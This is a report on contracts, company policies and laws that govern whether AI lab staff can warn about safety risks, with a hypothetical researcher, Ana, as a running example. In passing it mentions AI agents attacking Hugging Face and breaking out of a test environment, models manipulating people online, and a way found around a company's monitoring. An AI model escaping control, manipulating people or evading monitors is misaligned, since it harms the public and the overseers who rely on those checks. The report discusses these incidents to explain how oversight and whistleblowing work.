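Suppose Ana leaves a company with a clause like DeepMind's and believes that the clause has no legal force. She would then be certain of winning a lawsuit, but she would still have legal costs. If she expects to be 50,000 pounds out of pocket after winning and puts the chance of a lawsuit at 2 per cent, the expected cost of speaking is 1,000 pounds. If the company withdrew its promise and she raised her estimate to 10 per cent, the expected cost would be 5,000 pounds. Deleting the clause would remove this cost.

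These invented sums are far smaller than the $600,000 that Ana stood to lose, on average, by refusing OpenAI's exit papers. The DeepMind clause is probably a much weaker restraint on someone who has already left and taken legal advice. Liguori and Kirsch both spoke despite it, but their decisions are weak evidence about people who stayed silent. An employee who has never consulted a lawyer may imagine a far greater risk. One current employee told the Post that if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

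Removing the clause would not end all of the fear at DeepMind. Liguori told the BBC that colleagues feared retaliation and damage to their careers. Google did not need a nondisparagement clause in April 2024 to fire about 28 US employees in the week after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. A workers' group later put the total at about 50. HR NEWS reports that Google said it fired them for physically disrupting its offices, while some of those dismissed said that many of them had never entered the buildings.

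Google has given staff a firmer commitment about speech before. The company had restricted what employees could say about the US government's antitrust case against it. According to NABET-CWA's *Alphabet Workers-CWA Members Win Free Speech Fight with Google*, a US union then reached an agreement with Google that protected all Google workers' right to speak freely about the case. The agreement covered only that case, and the union's president based it on US workers' right to discuss their working conditions. Still, it gave employees an organisation that could object if Google broke the agreement. In May 2026, Paul reports, DeepMind's British staff called for union recognition and an independent ethics oversight body. Such a body could have given an overruled researcher somewhere to go besides management and the press.

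### Google's side of the dispute

A Google spokesperson quoted by NDTV said the company has "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility". Google also points to dedicated channels for raising concerns with senior leaders and to policies against retaliation. Unlike a public statement, these channels let employees discuss secret details with people who can change a decision. But Kirsch's experience suggests that raising concerns internally has limits. He raised the clause formally in September, and by his account Google did nothing about it. Google made its promise at the end of October, after he and Liguori had gone public.

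Employers also have a reasonable interest in limiting public attacks by current staff. A researcher who denounces a product while working on it may cause difficulties for colleagues, and readers may mistake a personal view for a company finding. Spider's Web adds that being critical does not make employees impartial. They may misjudge a risk, lack knowledge of the business or disagree with a lawful decision. The article opposes both silencing staff and turning every internal dispute into a public leak.

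The worry about leaks supports a confidentiality duty, which Google could keep while deleting the nondisparagement clause. If critics are wrong, the company can answer them in public, and it has far more information than they do. The case for limiting criticism is also much stronger during employment than after it. Google seems to accept this for new hires, since it removed only the part of the clause that applied after they left. It has not publicly explained why it treats earlier hires differently.

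Changing old contracts takes some work, particularly if their terms differ, but Google would not have to negotiate with each person, because a company can give up its own rights in a written release. OpenAI did this for most of its former staff in May 2024, within a week of the first news report.

### Anthropic's severance agreements

In July 2024, Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in a comment on the forum LessWrong that the company had routinely included nondisparagement terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said that Anthropic had never tied these terms to vested equity. He also said that the company had since concluded that using them routinely conflicted with its mission, and had begun removing them from its standard agreements in June.

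A severance agreement offers a departing employee money they would not otherwise receive, often in return for giving up legal claims. If the agreement includes a promise not to criticise the company, the employee can refuse to sign and keep everything they have already earned. The pressure to sign is weaker than under OpenAI's exit papers, though it may still be considerable for someone who has just lost their job. The payment also makes the promise easier to enforce.

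McCandlish wrote that people who had already signed were free to say so, and expressed regret that some agreements had been unclear on this point. He also promised that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against anyone who wanted to raise concerns about safety at the company, but he did not announce a full release. Like Google's message to its staff, his promise left the clause in place. Google's promise covered any criticism, but only by former staff, while Anthropic's covered only safety concerns.

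In October 2024 Anthropic added a broader commitment to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety procedures. The company promised not to impose nondisparagement obligations that could impede or discourage current, prospective or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns about it. The policy still allowed nondisparagement clauses if they left people free to raise such concerns and to disclose that the clauses existed. Anthropic can revise the policy on its own, just as Google can withdraw a promise, but an employee whose contract contains these exceptions keeps them if the policy changes.

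Both the 2024 promise and the policy depend on what counts as a safety concern. Ana's claim that a model had crossed a danger threshold would clearly count. Liguori told the broadcaster Democracy Now! that the danger came from people's decisions to integrate AI into military systems without limits, and she thought that attention to "rogue" models let company leaders avoid blame. Some people would call her complaint a safety concern, and others would call it a political objection. An Anthropic employee with the same complaint and an old severance agreement would need to know whether the company considered it a safety concern before speaking, and might have to ask the people they wanted to criticise.

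## Staff confidentiality duties and the "right to warn" letter

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, while employed at Anthropic as an alignment science lead, wrote on X that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for keeping superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) true to human intentions, according to Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026).

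A confidentiality duty did not forbid such a post, because Hubinger was giving an opinion, but a nondisparagement clause like the one in some Google DeepMind contracts might have. He added that he thought the risk from present models was low, citing a risk report that Anthropic had already published. He would normally have needed the company's permission to cite an unpublished test.

Staff may also find it harder to tell when they are breaking a confidentiality duty than when they are breaking a nondisparagement term. A researcher usually knows when she is criticising her employer, but she may not learn that the company considers a planning date or a rough idea secret until it objects. Employers in the United States can usually dismiss someone without first proving a breach of contract, so the company's own view of what was confidential often determines whether she loses her job.

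### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its superalignment team, in the spring of 2024 and told employees that he had leaked information. He gave his account that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

In 2023 Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing its key research secrets or its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He sent it to a few colleagues and company leaders, and he said most of them found it helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he also sent it to a couple of board members. Within days he learned that the leadership was very unhappy about this, and human resources gave him an official warning. By his account, someone in human resources told him it was racist to worry about Chinese espionage.

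The alleged leak involved a different document, which set out ideas about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Aschenbrenner had spent a day writing it and had sent it to three outside researchers for comment. He said this was normal practice at the company at the time, and that he had first removed a reference to a future computing cluster. When he pressed OpenAI to say what was confidential, it pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He thought the line was harmless because OpenAI had publicly set a four-year timeline for its superalignment work.

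Aschenbrenner said the company told him it would have given him only a warning for the leak if he had not already had one for the memo. It also complained that he had not been forthcoming about who had received the document, and a lawyer questioned him about his team's loyalty.

OpenAI disputes this. Its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said that the company appreciated Aschenbrenner's concerns and that they "did not lead to his separation", according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). She was responding to news that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system, a breach the company had told staff about in April 2023. In a further statement quoted by CryptoSlate, she said OpenAI had dealt with that incident and informed the board before Aschenbrenner joined. He says the incident came after he wrote the memo, though he and Bourgeois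 may have been talking about different incidents.

Outsiders can't tell whether the memo counted against him, since they have only his memory of what OpenAI told him and the company's short denial. He conceded that he could have been more diplomatic, and Patel suggested that OpenAI might argue in its defense that he had gone outside the chain of command. He may also have technically broken a broad confidentiality duty, even if the document was harmless. But if he is right about the warning, he was penalized for going to the board, which exposes no secrets to outsiders.

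A duty this broad gives an employer grounds to dismiss almost any researcher who has asked outsiders for advice, whatever OpenAI's motive was. Researchers who have already annoyed the leadership have more reason to fear it. When OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak and two other safety researchers in 2026, it again said that they had mishandled sensitive information, and the dismissed researchers again said that the reason was their efforts on behalf of safety.

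### The letter of 4 June 2024

Aschenbrenner's interview appeared on the same day as *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the letter's thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, as did two former ones. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any company to give his name. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

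The signatories argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and they did not believe that special corporate structures, such as a nonprofit board, were enough to overcome them. Without effective government oversight, they argued, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold the companies accountable, but broad confidentiality agreements let them raise a concern only with the company that may be ignoring it. The signatories considered whistleblower law inadequate because it leaves out risks that no law yet regulates.

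The "right to warn" letter slightly overstated its claim that staff could raise concerns only with their company. Even OpenAI's old exit agreement allowed former staff to report to state and federal agencies. But if Ana, the hypothetical researcher whose employer overruled her, had reported a worrying test result to an agency in 2024, the agency would usually have had no rule to enforce.

### Four principles

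The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles.

The first principle commits a company not to make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticism over "risk-related concerns", or to punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". This would remove nondisparagement clauses as far as they cover risk, along with the threat to equity used to enforce them. Staff could then make their opinions public, though they would still have a duty of confidentiality. The wording about economic benefits goes further than OpenAI's May 2024 promise not to cancel vested units, because it also covers shutting a critic out of a tender offer.

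The signatories also wanted a "verifiably anonymous" process for raising concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise. This wouldn't by itself remove any contract term. But the recipients would have little to examine without evidence, so for the process to work, a company would have to make an exception to its confidentiality duty for all three, which would open three of the five routes. "Verifiably" presumably means that employees could check for themselves that the company can't trace a report. Technology can't guarantee this, because if only four people know the result of Ana's test, anyone who reports it is one of four suspects.

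Under the third principle, staff could also raise risk-related concerns with the public, as long as the company's trade secrets and other intellectual property are "appropriately protected". This would narrow the confidentiality duty from everything non-public to information with commercial value. Ana could reveal that her team asked for another month of testing and did not get it. It is less clear whether she could reveal her test result, since competitors could learn about the model's abilities from it. The signatories did not say who would decide what counts as a trade secret.

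Under the fourth principle, a company would promise not to retaliate against current or former employees who publicly share risk-related confidential information "after other processes have failed". The confidentiality duty would stay in the contract, but the company would give up the right to punish people who, as a last resort, break it. The principle would therefore protect public disclosure of evidence as well as opinions.

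### When staff could publish confidential information

The signatories accepted limits on this last freedom. Their rule works as follows:

1. If the company has an adequate process for anonymous reports to its board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation, staff use that process first.
2. If the process fails, they may go public, and the company may not retaliate.
3. If the company has no such process, they may take their concerns to the public straight away.
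4. In every case, they avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily.

An adequate process has to reach all three recipients, so a hotline that reaches only the company's lawyers or only its board does not qualify. This gives companies a reason to build the full process, because until they do, they can't object that an employee skipped it.

The wording leaves unclear whether staff without an adequate process may disclose confidential information. The signatories wrote that these staff keep the freedom to report their "concerns" to the public, but did not repeat the words "confidential information" there. On a narrow reading, these staff could voice only opinions. It is very unlikely that the signatories wanted this, because it would give them less freedom than staff whose company had built a process that failed.

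Suppose Ana's employer has adopted all four principles and built the reporting process. The chief executive has overruled her, saying that the network her model broke into was weaker than a real one. She sends her result, nine successes in twenty attempts, to the board, a regulator and the expert organisation. The experts can test that claim, which a journalist would struggle to do. They might ask for a test on a stronger network and find that the model succeeds only once in twenty attempts. Ana would then have good reason to drop the matter, and attackers would have learned nothing from her report.

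If the model succeeded eight times and the board still kept it on the market, Ana could publish. She would need to give the results and describe the strength of the network, but not the commands the model had used.

If the company had no adequate process, she could publish as soon as the chief executive overruled her, even though the question about the network was still open. The principles would not protect Ben, the outside evaluator who reached the same conclusion, in either case, because they cover only current and former employees.

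### Objections to the principles

A developer might object that letting staff publish confidential information will expose trade secrets and help attackers. The signatories partly address this by agreeing to protect intellectual property and minimize unnecessary disclosures, but they don't mention security. METR's discovery of a way around Anthropic's monitoring, for instance, was evidence of a risk but would also have helped an attacker. If an employee reported such a flaw and nobody acted, the fourth principle would allow publication, limited only by the word "unnecessarily". A ban on publishing details of unfixed flaws would prevent this while still letting staff say that a serious flaw existed. Safety staff may well support such a rule, given that Aschenbrenner wanted OpenAI to guard its secrets better.

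The principles could also damage trust inside a company. If engineers expect the press to report their disagreements, they may write less down, and executives may leave safety researchers out of meetings. The people who assess the company's systems would then learn less about them. The signatories can reply that a company with an adequate process gets the first chance to address a concern, so publication shouldn't come as a surprise. If a company has no such process, they can reply only that it could create one.

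Some insiders will be wrong, and the more people who are free to publish, the more often this will matter. Suppose a developer has 50 safety researchers and is about to release a model that is in fact safe. Each researcher has a 2 per cent chance of mistakenly concluding that the danger justifies a public warning. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64

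A safe release would set off a false alarm almost two times in three, even though each researcher is right 98 per cent of the time. Now suppose that the researchers must consult the expert organisation first, and that it persuades four out of five of the mistaken ones to drop the matter. Each researcher's chance of raising a false alarm falls to 0.4 per cent, and the chance of at least one falls to

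1 − 0.996^50 ≈ 0.18

The numbers are invented, and both results would be lower because colleagues who share data tend to make the same mistakes. Still, the example shows why the expert organisation is so valuable and why going straight to the public is risky. The signatories also set no standard of belief that a warning has to meet, though they could have required good faith and reasonable grounds without giving up much.

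The signatories do not say who decides that a process has failed. If the employee decides, anyone whom the board disappoints can publish, and having to use the process first only delays them. If the company decides, it will rarely find that its own process has failed. It is also unclear what counts as failure. Most people would call it a failure if the board never looked at Ana's result. But if the board studied the result, took the experts' advice and disagreed with her for defensible reasons, she would be overruling the board by publishing.

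A company could reduce the problem by setting a deadline for the board's answer and letting the expert organisation judge whether the answer dealt with the concern. Similarly, European whistleblower law may protect public disclosure if nobody takes appropriate action within a legal time limit, according to an appendix to OpenAI's policy.

### What OpenAI has adopted

OpenAI opened an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024, before the letter appeared. In its response to the letter, OpenAI mentioned the hotline and a new Safety and Security Committee led by members of its board, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The Decoder noted that the committee was not independent of management, since Sam Altman was a member.

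In October 2024 OpenAI published its internal *Raising Concerns Policy*. AIWI, a group that campaigns for AI companies to publish such policies, evaluated it with outside experts and sent OpenAI the findings. OpenAI issued an expanded version in January 2026. AIWI calls it the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies (*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy*, 2026).

In the new version, OpenAI (2026) separates AI safety concerns from misconduct. Staff can raise any good-faith concern that a model might harm people, for example because its safeguards are inadequate, without alleging that anyone broke a rule. This deals with the signatories' complaint about unregulated risk, at least within the company.

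If ordinary discussion doesn't resolve a concern, staff can take it to OpenAI's compliance team, openly or through the Integrity Line. The team consults specialists and tries to establish whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can then close the matter or take it to senior leaders, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. In misconduct cases, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days, but it sets no such deadlines for safety concerns.

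This review may help a checker nobody has listened to, but it offers much less to one the company has overruled. The executives in Ana's case had read her result and had the authority to decide, so the compliance team could conclude that the right people had made an informed decision without asking whether it was a good one.

| Route | What OpenAI's January 2026 policy provides |
|---|---|
| Senior management | Open through ordinary discussion or the compliance team |
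| The board | Its safety committee, if the compliance team escalates the concern |
| An independent expert body | No provision |
| A regulator or legislator | Open at any time, without telling the company; includes Congress |
| The public | No general protection; OpenAI lists media leaks as an example of misconduct |

The 2024 exit papers did not include this express freedom to go to Congress. OpenAI also tells staff they can report potentially catastrophic safety issues to the California Attorney General's hotline.

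But OpenAI's process still isn't adequate by the signatories' definition, because it offers no channel to an independent expert organisation. Staff also have to rely partly on OpenAI's word that reports are anonymous. OpenAI says it can't access the metadata of anonymous reports, but it doesn't explain how someone could check this before using the line. The policy covers contractors and others who provide services to the company, but it mentions former employees only in the European appendix.

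### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has organised much of its reporting system around its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its *Voluntary Commitments* lists an emergency system for incidents involving harmful uses of its services, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting potential violations of its safety commitments under that policy.

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked five developers whether they had a whistleblowing policy for frontier AI staff and whether outsiders could read it. OpenAI linked to its published policy, while Anthropic answered that its policy was not public but that it expected to share more soon, according to the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). Anthropic has since published its rules on reporting violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy.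 AIWI points out that these rules are not a complete whistleblowing policy, because Anthropic handles other misconduct under separate policies that it had not published. AIWI adds that research partners and evaluation organisations seem to be allowed to use the reporting channel, which might give Ben a way to report concerns to the company.

In March 2026 Anthropic posted an update that added reporting channels and let employees ask informally whether something might be a violation (Anthropic, 2026). How much this helps depends on what the Responsible Scaling Policy requires. Anthropic rewrote that policy in February 2026 and revised it three more times by the end of May. If Ana worked there and the company had ignored one of the policy's requirements, she could report a violation. But if the policy let executives judge whether the model had crossed a threshold, and they had judged that it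 hadn't, she could report that she disagreed but might have no violation to report.

In April 2026, Anthropic also authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust to request external reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. This comes closer to the expert organisation the signatories wanted. An employee who persuaded the trust that a report was wrong might get it reviewed, but the trust decides whether to request a review.

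Google DeepMind's channels are harder to judge from outside. Google has said it has dedicated ways to reach senior leaders and policies against retaliation, but Andreas Kirsch said his formal complaint of September 2026 changed nothing. AIWI, which campaigns for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, said only OpenAI had done so. The group also says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust the policies that cover them. Publication would help employees know and understand the policies, but those who have heard an account like Aschenbrenner's may need to see a colleague use a channel safely before they trust it.

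### What staff disclosed when they resigned in 2026

By 2026, AI company staff spoke publicly far more freely than in 2024. In July, more than 1,100 of them signed a petition asking the US government to support a way to "deliberately pace" AI development, according to The National's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026). People who resigned over safety also spoke openly, but the best-known relied mostly on opinion and already public facts.

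Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives", and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about dangers of AI development* (2026). Two current Anthropic employees, including Hubinger, publicly agreed with him.

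Supporters and critics called Coxon a whistleblower, but he rejected the label. In Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he said that he revealed no company secrets and only said in public what AI researchers discuss in private. He also said he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. His claim that many executives are privately afraid came closer to inside information, but outsiders can't verify it.

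In November he accused Anthropic of planning to begin recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors, as early as 2027. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports the accusation but cites no supporting evidence from inside the company.

Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his equity there would have vested, so he had none to lose by speaking. He still held his OpenAI equity in November, after two months of public criticism. This fits OpenAI's 2024 promise not to cancel anyone's units for speaking out.

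His opinions had a large effect even without secret evidence. Within days the heads of rival laboratories agreed that AI development should slow down, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. But the public already knew that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which made a general warning easier to believe. Critics still dismissed the fears as overblown, and some saw his resignation as part of a plot to bring in regulation. Ana wants only to stop the release of one model. She would have to convince people that it is more dangerous than the company admits, and for that she needs her test result.

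Joe Benton, who had managed a team on Anthropic's safety staff, announced his departure three days after Coxon's. He warned that a company could lose control of its systems "without the public ever knowing", according to Hindustan Times' *'We may not survive this'*. He cited the Hugging Face attack and incidents in which Anthropic's models had manipulated people online as examples of worrying behaviour.

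According to Business Standard's *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (2026), Benton also called on companies to disclose their progress towards recursive self-improvement and to report safety incidents and near misses. A safety manager may know a good deal about these things, but a confidentiality duty normally prevents him from publishing what the company hasn't. Benton said he would join METR to evaluate AI risks from outside. The agreements METR signs will partly determine what he can learn and publish about a developer's systems there.

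## Laws that override confidentiality contracts

Laws can override the confidentiality terms that METR and its staff sign. Some laws void contract terms that would stop someone from reporting to the authorities. Others leave the terms in force but forbid the company to punish the person who made the report. A researcher usually needs both kinds of protection, because an employer that can't sue her for breaking a contract may still be able to dismiss her.

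Each of these laws protects only certain people, and only when they raise certain subjects with certain recipients. The table compares the ones most likely to help someone who checks AI systems. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices what companies tell investors. SB 53 is California's 2025 law on frontier AI, and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act is a bill that Congress has not passed.

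| Law | Who has protection | What subject matter counts | Which routes it covers | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 (US) | Any individual | Possible violations of securities law | Regulator: the SEC only | The SEC can fine the company |
| Trade-secret immunity, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) (US) | Any individual | Suspected violations of any law | Government officials, in confidence; also a lawyer | Immunity from trade-secret claims |
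| National Labor Relations Act (US) | Most private-sector employees, except supervisors | Pay and working conditions | Management, agencies and the public | Labour board can strike out a term and order reinstatement and back pay |
| Labor Code section 1102.5 (California) | Employees | Suspected violations of law | Management; government agencies | Lawsuit for damages and legal fees |
| SB 53 (California) | Employees responsible for the most serious AI risks | Danger from a "catastrophic risk"; violations of SB 53's transparency rules | Management; the board, through quarterly summaries; state attorney general; federal authorities | Lawsuit, court orders and legal fees |
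| Labor Law section 740 (New York) | Current and former employees; individual contractors | Suspected violations of law; substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Management; public bodies, including legislators | Lawsuit for reinstatement, lost pay and legal fees |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law; substantial and specific danger; risk of theft of advanced AI | Management; regulators, law enforcement and Congress | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees |
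| Employment Rights Act 1996 (UK) | Workers, including agency staff | Crimes, breaches of legal duty, danger to health or safety, and some other failures | Management; listed regulators; anyone else, including the press, on strict conditions | Contract term is void; tribunal can award compensation |
| Whistleblower Directive (EU) | Current and former staff, contractors, contractors' staff and connected organisations | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws | Internal channels; authorities; the public, on conditions | No liability for the disclosure; national remedies for retaliation |

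None of these laws specifically protects reports to an independent expert body. British law would treat such a report much like a report to a newspaper, and the American laws mostly don't cover it. This may matter to Tomek Korbak, who said OpenAI dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR, one such body. If he had instead taken information about a serious danger to California's attorney general, he would have had a much stronger legal claim.

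### Securities law and the complaint about OpenAI

Under SEC Rule 21F-17 (*Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, Code of Federal Regulations), "No person may take any action to impede an individual" from contacting SEC staff about a possible violation. Such actions include threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement, so a company can break the rule without punishing anyone.

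In the first case under SEC Rule 21F-17, the engineering company KBR paid a $130,000 penalty over a confidentiality agreement, according to *Rule 21F-17 Violations*, a guide by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, the law firm that represented the whistleblower. The SEC has since read the rule broadly. Mondaq's *Has the SEC Put the Proverbial Horse Before the Cart* describes a case against an employer that gave separation pay only to people who declared that they had filed no complaint against it with any federal agency. OpenAI's private ownership was no defence, because the SEC has also enforced the rule against several privately held companies, according to ACC Central Ohio, a group for company lawyers.

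In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. They made four allegations:

1. The nondisparagement clauses had no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
2. Employees needed the company's consent before they gave confidential information to federal authorities.
3. Employees had to keep the agreements secret, although the agreements themselves broke securities law.
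4. Employees had to give up the money that the SEC pays to successful whistleblowers.

The exit papers that Vox published support only some of the whistleblowers' allegations. OpenAI's General Release let departing staff give information to federal agencies, which weakens the first two allegations, at least for that document. But staff signed several agreements, and the whistleblowers may have meant others. The fourth allegation closely matches the waiver in the General Release. In 2023, the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over a similar waiver.

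The waiver could cost a whistleblower a lot of money. The SEC can reward people whose information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million (Kramer Levin, *SEC Whistleblower Protection Rule Not Restricted to Employee Whistleblowers*). Awards range from 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected, so a $5 million penalty could bring someone between $500,000 and $1.5 million. The chance of such an award might make it easier for an employee with most of her savings in OpenAI equity to risk a report.

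OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected these reports and that it had already removed nondisparagement terms from its exit paperwork. The SEC usually keeps its investigations secret, and in the year after the complaint it announced no action against OpenAI over the agreements. A fine the size of Monolith's would have been trivial for OpenAI.

The rule also covers only securities law. Releasing a dangerous model doesn't by itself violate that law, but it might if the company had told investors that the model stayed below the danger threshold. Ana, the hypothetical safety researcher, could then take her unpublished test result to the SEC as evidence of a misleading statement, whatever her contract said. SEC staff would examine what the company had told investors, but they wouldn't judge whether the model was safe enough to release.

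### Trade secrets and working conditions

To report anything useful, Ana would usually have to disclose data that her employer considers a trade secret. The federal statute 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) protects her from trade-secret claims if she discloses the data in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The provision about lawyers may be the most useful to her, because it lets her show the evidence to her own lawyer before deciding whether to report.

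The immunity doesn't protect people who disclose dangers that break no law. As written, it also applies only to claims under trade-secret law, so an employer might still sue for breach of a confidentiality agreement, though a court may be reluctant to let a contract override the statute. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements with employees and contractors. If an employer doesn't, the agreement stays valid, but the employer can't recover extra damages or legal fees if it later sues that employee or contractor under the federal trade-secret statute.

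Labour law limits what an employer can put in a severance agreement. The National Labor Relations Act gives most private-sector employees the right to discuss their working conditions and act together to improve them. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board ruled that an employer breaks the law merely by offering a severance agreement whose broad confidentiality and nondisparagement terms make employees give up these rights. A federal appeals court upheld the result in 2024 without endorsing all of the board's reasoning. The ruling overturned two board decisions from 2020, and a later board could overturn it too.

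Even on its broadest reading, the ruling gives safety warnings little protection. If Ana complained that her team had to work 90-hour weeks to finish its tests, she would be discussing her working conditions, but if she said that the model could break into networks, she would mostly be discussing a danger to the public. The Act also excludes supervisors and independent contractors, which leaves out the heads of safety teams and many outside testers.

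### California's SB 53

Since January 2026, SB 53, an AI safety law, has barred frontier developers from using a contract or policy to stop a "covered employee" from reporting certain dangers, and from retaliating against one who does. The California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a covered employee as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

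Ana fits the definition because she tests models for dangerous abilities. An engineer on the training team who saw the same result probably wouldn't. Jacob Coxon, who trained models at Anthropic, might not have qualified either. The definition leaves out contractors and doesn't mention former employees.

One of the two things a covered employee can report is a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The legal definition of a catastrophic risk has several parts:

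- The risk is "foreseeable and material".
- Through its development, storage, use or deployment of a model, the developer would materially contribute to the harm.
- More than 50 people die or suffer serious injuries, or property losses and damage exceed $1 billion.
- The harm arises from a single incident.
- In that incident the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder, assault, extortion or theft.

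The Legislature excluded information that is already public in similar form, harm that the model did not materially contribute to, and lawful federal government activity. A Californian who objected to lawful military uses of AI, as Sofia Liguori did at Google DeepMind, would therefore have no claim on this ground.

Because the harm must come from a single incident, a model could steal $10 million from each of 200 companies in separate thefts, for a total loss of $2 billion, without any theft coming near the threshold. The Legislature also didn't specify how likely the harm has to be before the risk is "material". Lawyers could argue either way about whether a 1 per cent chance of a $2 billion loss, which is an expected loss of $20 million, is enough. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) consider the threshold too high for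 risks as uncertain as those of frontier AI.

A covered employee can also report a violation of SB 53's transparency rules, without showing any catastrophic risk. The law requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and comply with it (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). A developer that ignored its own danger threshold used to break only a voluntary promise, but in California it may now be breaking the law. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower statute, protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency, so the engineer on the training team could report this too.

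SB 53 may also help an overruled employee reach the board. A large developer must run an anonymous internal reporting process, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and give its officers and directors quarterly summaries of the reports and its responses, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). The directors would at least learn that someone had objected, but a quarterly summary could arrive after the company has released the model.

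Reports to the state stay out of public records. The attorney general may share them with the Legislature, the governor or the federal government, but must first seriously consider trade secrets and security.

### New York's call for AI whistleblowers

On 17 September 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged workers to report "dangerous" or potentially unlawful conduct in AI development to the state (Gurrieri, 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). Her office accepts complaints through a confidential online portal. Mondaq lists the laws she could use against a company, including a state law on data security, the federal law against computer hacking and, from 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act.

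The RAISE Act will require large developers to publish their safety measures and report incidents promptly. In November, New York Attorney General James set up a special unit to lead enforcement of the act, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). Staff will therefore have more violations to report and a better-equipped office to report them to.

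The RAISE Act appears to contain no whistleblower protection, so staff in New York have to rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which is broader than SB 53 in most respects. It covers former employees and individual contractors, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether or not the danger is catastrophic or unlawful. Most states protect only reports of legal violations, and Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception. Employees normally have to try to tell their employer before they go to a public body, which an overruled checker has already done.

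### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a federal bill, would extend a standard like New York's to the whole country. Its definition of an "AI violation" would include any failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. Staff would need only a reasonable belief that such a failure had occurred.

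Sayidali and colleagues apply this to the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Suppose an OpenAI employee had realised beforehand that a model might break out of its test environment, and had warned a government body. They argue that it is unclear whether current law would have protected that employee. The bill would have protected the employee if the danger was specific enough. Federal law has applied that test to government employees for decades, so judges would not have to invent one.

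The bill also covers security lapses that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology, the risk Leopold Aschenbrenner warned about in his 2023 memo. It protects reports to supervisors and to anyone else working for the employer who could deal with the problem. If that includes directors, the bill would have let Aschenbrenner challenge the official warning he says he received after sending the memo to board members. It would not have protected him for sending the planning document to three outside researchers.

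The bill would also protect former staff by forbidding discrimination in the terms of "post-employment", which might prevent a company from excluding a whistleblower from a tender offer. No contract could waive these rights or require someone to go through arbitration before seeking a remedy.

The bill protects only a "lawful act", and a company might argue that breaking a confidentiality agreement is unlawful and so unprotected. The bill's ban on waivers suggests that this argument would fail, because otherwise any employer could cancel the protection by contract. Congress could settle the question by expressly voiding confidentiality terms that conflict with the protection.

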